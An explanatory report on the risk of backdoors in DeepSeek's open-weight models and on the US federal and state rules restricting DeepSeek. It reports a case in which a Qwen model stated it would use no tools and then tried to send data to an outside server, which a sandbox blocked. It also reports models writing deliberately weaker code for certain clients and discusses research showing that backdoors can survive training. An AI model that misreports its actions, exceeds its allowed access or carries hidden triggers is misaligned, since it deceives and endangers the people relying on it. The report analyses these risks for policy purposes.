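Hartford is right that CAISI's 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of a backdoor or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. That's only mildly reassuring, because none of the tests that CAISI announced looked for backdoors. The published backdoor scanners haven't been shown to work on models of R1's size. Researchers have had R1's weights since January 2025 without reporting a backdoor, which is some evidence against one, but they could have missed a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger.

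The closest thing to a public alarm involved Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In October 2026, Cohere, a rival AI company, asked the model to write a rule for detecting a security threat. According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, the model wrote that it wouldn't use any tools and then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. IBTimes UK reported the incident under the headline *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026).

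The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes reports that the destination varied. A backdoor built to steal data would presumably send it to an address its maker controlled, so the variation suggests a confused agent, though it doesn't rule out a backdoor. The sandbox contained the incident before anyone knew the cause.

Another Qwen result resembles what CrowdStrike found in R1. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was supposedly working for a US defence contractor. Deliberate sabotage could explain this, but so could an accidental association from training, and comparing the code can't show which is responsible.

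### Whether derivative models inherit backdoors

Fedasiuk warns that companies building on a Chinese model inherit any backdoors it contains. This is plausible for fine-tuned models. "Sleeper Agents" showed that backdoors can survive further training, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't easily train against it.

The risk may be lower for a model trained only on another model's outputs (distillation). If the trigger never comes up while the original model is producing the training examples, those examples won't show the hidden behaviour. No one has tested this directly with a backdoor in a DeepSeek model, but there is some evidence about censorship. Albergotti describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar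 one about something else. The original refused sensitive questions or whitewashed its answers, but the new model didn't inherit the censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the original answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that there was.

That was a single pair of models. The insecure code that CrowdStrike found in R1 also appeared in DeepSeek's Llama derivative, so distillation evidently doesn't guarantee that the new model will be free of the original's flaws.

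It may also be hard to tell that a product is a derivative. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the networking company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the models a product was built on. An office that avoids everything called DeepSeek might still be running a model derived from it.

### Chinese law and the doubt about closed models

Those who favour restrictions aren't reassured by the lack of evidence of backdoors. Fedasiuk argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of them. Since the same is true of American models, the case for singling out DeepSeek rests largely on Chinese law, which could require the company to help the country's intelligence services.

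Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a precedent for acting on that kind of risk. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked. The department reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that its software had privileged access to customers' computers.

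But antivirus software also receives constant updates, so Russia could have ordered an attack long after a customer installed it. Nobody in China can alter weights that are already on the welfare office's server. DeepSeek would have had to plant the backdoor before release, in a file that anyone can keep and examine later with better tools. That makes a backdoor risky for a government to order, though still possible, and the office has to consider that possibility again whenever it downloads a new version.

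Defenders of open weights add that closed models carry the same doubt. Closed models are harder to check in one respect, because Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, which customers don't have. The provider can also change the model at any time. CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China alleged that the American company's tool could send it users' locations and identifying details without their consent. The accusation concerned software rather than model weights, but Chinese customers have much the same reason to distrust an American supplier as Americans have to distrust DeepSeek.

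This argument works better as a reply to the claim that only Chinese models could have backdoors than as advice to an American welfare office. The office may reasonably prefer an American supplier because it is subject to American courts.

The remaining doubt matters more for some uses than for others. If the office uses R1 only to summarise letters on an isolated machine, the worst a backdoor could do is produce a bad summary, which staff can check against the letter. The risk is greater for a defence contractor that uses R1 to write software, because a backdoor triggered by the contractor's name could put a flaw in code that ships to customers.

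## What federal and state bans cover

Most rules on DeepSeek ban particular software, regardless of how an office uses it. In early 2025 they usually banned DeepSeek's app, and by 2026 federal rules also covered its models and other companies' products built with them.

### The first bills and state orders

On 6 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121), according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). Senator Jacky Rosen introduced a Senate version, S. 765. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring executive agencies to remove any "covered application" from their systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers.

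On its natural reading, the U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* doesn't cover DeepSeek's weights when someone else runs them. The bill defines a covered application as DeepSeek's app or "any successor application or service developed or provided by High Flyer" or by a company that High Flyer owns. If a federal agency uses R1 on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft provides the service, not High Flyer or DeepSeek. A lawyer could argue that DeepSeek partly "developed" the service, since it depends on the model, but the weights came out alongside the app and are hardly its successor. If the agency runs the weights on its own server, there is no outside service for the definition to cover.

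If "successor" qualifies "service" as well as "application", the bill might not cover even DeepSeek's own API, which is offered alongside the app rather than as its successor. A court would probably include the API anyway, because a ban that let agencies send the same prompts to the same servers through the API would make little sense.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, also from early 2025, is far broader. It would prohibit private citizens as well as agencies from importing AI technology developed in China. If downloading a file counts as importing it, a hobbyist who downloaded R1 to a home computer would be breaking the law. The ban would apply because the model was developed in China, even if no data went back there.

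State governors acted faster than Congress. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed on 10 and 11 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas complained of "data-harvesting AI", which describes the app but not a downloaded model. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York cited both foreign surveillance and censorship, but her state's ban covered only DeepSeek's application on state-managed devices and networks. R1's weights also produce censored answers, so her concern about censorship applies to self-hosted copies too.

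By August 2025 more than a dozen states had banned DeepSeek on state equipment, the University of Idaho's chief information officer, Dan Ewart, told The Argonaut. Kansas, one of the states that named the model, passed HB 2313, which covers "the AI model DeepSeek" and any models that DeepSeek's research company, its subsidiaries or its successors own or control, according to a summary by the Kansas Legislature (2025). Governor Laura Kelly signed it on 8 April. The law bars state devices from accessing these models and requires state agencies to block them on their networks, according to Byte Back's *Kansas Enacts Law Banning State Use of DeepSeek*.

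If the welfare office with R1 in its basement were in Kansas, it would probably be breaking this law even though DeepSeek received no data, because staff would be using state computers to reach a model that the law names. It is less clear whether the law covers R1 1776, the version that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. DeepSeek doesn't control that version, so the answer depends on whether "the AI model DeepSeek" includes a modified copy.

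Startland News' *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate* (2025) reports that the Kansas bill's sponsor, Nick Hoheisel, removed a clause that would have banned installing any application that lets users access a listed model. Read literally, that clause could have covered web browsers.

### Federal rules that reach the weights

Federal departments first restricted DeepSeek on their own devices. In 2025, Commerce Department bureaus told staff that access to DeepSeek was "broadly prohibited" on government equipment, according to a message Freifeld quotes in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

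The Energy Department's rule went further. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, Ewart and Nomura (2025) told University of Idaho employees that the department prohibited DeepSeek's products, "including downloadable 'open weights' AI models", on its own devices, on equipment bought with its money and on anything connected to its network, even indirectly. A laboratory therefore couldn't run R1 on a server bought with an Energy Department grant, even if the server was offline.

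The university's memo dates from August, but the department's guidance is older. Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, identifies it as a memorandum to chief information officers dated 28 March 2025. Wilcox works for the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, and the letter extended the rule to all of the contractor's subcontractors and to their subcontractors. The letter did not restrict personal use on devices that can't reach the department's network.

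Ewart told The Argonaut that the university loses control of anything its staff type into the online model. That doesn't justify deleting downloaded copies, which the memo also required. Ewart's second reason, that the university had to follow the department's rules to keep its research funding, applied to both the online model and downloaded copies.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two bans on DeepSeek that differ in scope. Section 1532 covers the Defense Department. It gave the department 30 days to require the removal of "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", according to the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The ban also covers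 AI from High Flyer and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use any of this AI in performing a defence contract. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing or mission-critical work.

R1's weights are artificial intelligence that DeepSeek developed, so Section 1532 bans them wherever they run. The ban also covers the small models that DeepSeek derived from Llama and Qwen. R1 1776 is probably covered too, since it is mostly DeepSeek's work. The law doesn't make clear whether it covers a model that an American company trained only on DeepSeek's outputs, which contains none of DeepSeek's weights. The law firm Freshfields expects the word "successor" to cause this kind of uncertainty (*AI Supply Chain and Security*, 2026).

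Freshfields also describes the definition of banned AI as including models from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but the text automatically bans only DeepSeek and High Flyer. For models from the other companies, it requires the Secretary only to consider guidance against them, and only where the Secretary finds a risk to national security.

Section 6604 covers national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors operate. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it bans "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which is almost the wording of the 2025 bill. So the same law contains a model ban for the military and an app ban for the intelligence agencies. The difference matters less for intelligence agencies that belong to the Defense Department, such as the National Security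 Agency, because they must obey both bans. Section 6604 doesn't bar the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department, from using self-hosted weights.

### The Homeland Security order

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, covers civilian federal agencies. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), these agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from agency systems. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals, but Woollacott (2026),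 in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that it does apply to federal contractors and subcontractors.

Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Agencies may have known in time, but a small supplier with DeepSeek somewhere in its product probably found out too late.

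Nobody outside DHS can be sure which third-party products the order covers. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an editorial written by an AI model, reports that the text never defines "implementations" and never uses the word "weights". Consider four products an agency might own:

- A chatbot that sends each question to DeepSeek's API in China.
- A search tool that runs R1 on an American cloud.
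- A model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's outputs, with none of DeepSeek's weights in it.
- An ordinary payroll program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

The ban covers the chatbot on any reading. It almost certainly covers the search tool, because a running copy of R1 is an implementation of DeepSeek's model in the usual technical sense. Whether it covers the third product depends on whether training on a model's outputs counts as "using" the model. The payroll program also fits the ban's wording, and Woollacott describes the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. Banning the program would be strange, since it contains no AI and an agency would have no way of knowing whether its supplier's programmers had used DeepSeek.

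The order doesn't mention the simplest case, an agency that has downloaded R1 itself. The purchasing ban doesn't apply to a free download. The removal rule applies if the weights count as a DeepSeek "product", which they probably do, since DeepSeek made and released them.

DHS's reasons apply much more to the app than to the weights. DHS explains that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad access to private companies' systems, and that prompts might give China useful intelligence. The passage on collecting personal information, which Woollacott quotes, begins "For DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", so DHS evidently knew that other instances existed and that this objection didn't apply to them.

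Only one of the reasons quoted in Bot Mutiny is directly about the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS follows it with research on the iPhone app, which isn't evidence about the models. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order's footnotes cite neither of the government's own evaluations of DeepSeek, although the first had found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack. DHS could have published a far better case for removing self-hosted models. It also reviewed evidence from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the order, and some of that may be stronger than what it published.

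The interim advice has the same gap. Bot Mutiny reports that agencies should monitor network traffic, add logging and watch for data leaving until they finish removing DeepSeek. Those steps would help with the app or a hijacked agent, but not with a flaw in code that a self-hosted model had written.

The table compares the measures. "Probably" and "unclear" mark places where the wording leaves room for argument.

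| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | Reason given | App | Hosted services | Self-hosted weights | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 (House bill) | Introduced; no reported passage | None in the text | Yes | DeepSeek's own, probably | No | No |
| Hawley's import bill | Early 2025 | Introduced; no reported passage | Separating US and Chinese AI | Probably | Probably | Yes, if a download is an import | Unclear |
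| Texas, New York and Virginia orders | January–February 2025 | No reported repeal | Espionage (Texas); surveillance and censorship (New York) | Yes | DeepSeek's own, probably | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Energy Department guidance | March 2025 | No reported withdrawal | Risk to research data, by the university's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Kansas HB 2313 | Signed April 2025 | In force since July 2025 | Chinese ownership or control | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
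| Defence law, Section 1532 | December 2025 | In force | None in the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those DeepSeek made; others unclear |
| Defence law, Section 6604 | December 2025 | In force | None in the text | Yes | DeepSeek's own, probably | No | No |
| DHS Order 2026-01 | July 2026, published October | In force | Mostly data transfer; possible malware | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, but how far is unclear |

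### The argument over a wider ban

All the measures in force apply to governments and those who work for them. In July 2026, after Moonshot released a strong new Kimi model, officials again discussed limits on everyone else. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists four plans that the administration had considered earlier:

1. The Commerce Department would put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with the companies on it.
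2. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese laboratories.
3. An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
4. The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials have since left, and one source told Axios that the government was now relying on purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

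The hosting plan is the most interesting of these, because it would make the company running the model liable for the model's failures. A host can test for hijacking and limit what an agent can do. But it can't honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, because no test can show that, so requiring a strict guarantee would amount to a ban. The plan also wouldn't cover self-hosting, where there is no separate host to hold liable.

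On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their investigators had sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report's fifth finding is that Chinese models are becoming riskier as they improve and that "their behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

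That fairly describes R1's tendency to write less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet. It is also a reason to test more thoroughly, and American models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss too. The committees would have to add the argument from Chinese law to justify banning only Chinese models. They come close to this in their foreword, where they warn that the developers "answer to Beijing".

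The recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction and setting durable rules with allies. None of these is a general ban, though the "durable rules" could include one. The committees concede that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance companies want, so a ban now would be expensive.

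Bot Mutiny recounts that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by collecting billions of tokens of their output. If this accusation of "illicit extraction" is true, it applies to the weights wherever they run. It is a reason to punish DeepSeek, but the way DeepSeek obtained its training data wouldn't make a welfare office that uses the model less secure.

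Opponents of a ban make two main arguments. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban, but that is not evidence about whether Chinese models are safe. The better argument is that the government should test models and restrict the ones that fail, as both Just Security's single standard and Ferrari's proposal to vet weights for federal systems would do. GLM-5.2 might then pass on resistance to hijacking, where DeepSeek's 2025 models failed. A ban on all Chinese models would treat them alike and give Chinese developers no reason to improve.

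Testing can't rule out backdoors, however, so a government mainly worried about them will want to exclude suppliers it doesn't trust. Section 1532 seems reasonable for defence software, where a hidden flaw could do great harm and the department can afford an alternative. A ban on a shop using R1 to summarise its customer reviews would be much harder to justify.

### Enforcing a ban on copied files

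An app ban is fairly easy to enforce. The University of Idaho blocked DeepSeek's website and API on its network, but blocking a web address doesn't remove files already on a disk. To deal with those files, Ewart and Nomura told staff to delete their copies and to find colleagues who might be using DeepSeek and tell them to stop.

An agency can search its own servers for R1. A full copy takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so it is hard to overlook, and a file's hash will identify an exact copy even if it has been renamed. But fine-tuning or compressing the weights changes the hash, and derivatives small enough to run on a laptop are much easier to miss. The House Homeland Security Committee draws a comparison with Huawei, whose equipment Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. A model can be harder to find than a radio on a mast because it can pass through several companies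 under new names, and replacing it may take months even after someone finds it.

Governments rely on suppliers to disclose whether their products use banned AI. The law firm Freshfields expects that defence contractors will have to certify that they use none, and that a false certification could make them liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That would give contractors a strong reason to question their own suppliers, but asking helps less when a supplier doesn't know which model its product was built on.

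A ban on private use would be harder still to enforce. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, yet Americans can still download its weights, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. A source told Axios, however, that putting Chinese laboratories on the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access". The government could order American sites such as Hugging Face to take down DeepSeek's files, which would stop many casual users and make companies nervous about keeping their copies. But R1's licence lets anyone republish it, so foreign sites could keep offering it.

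An American ban also would not restrain attackers abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banks have to defend against such tools whether or not their own staff may use DeepSeek.
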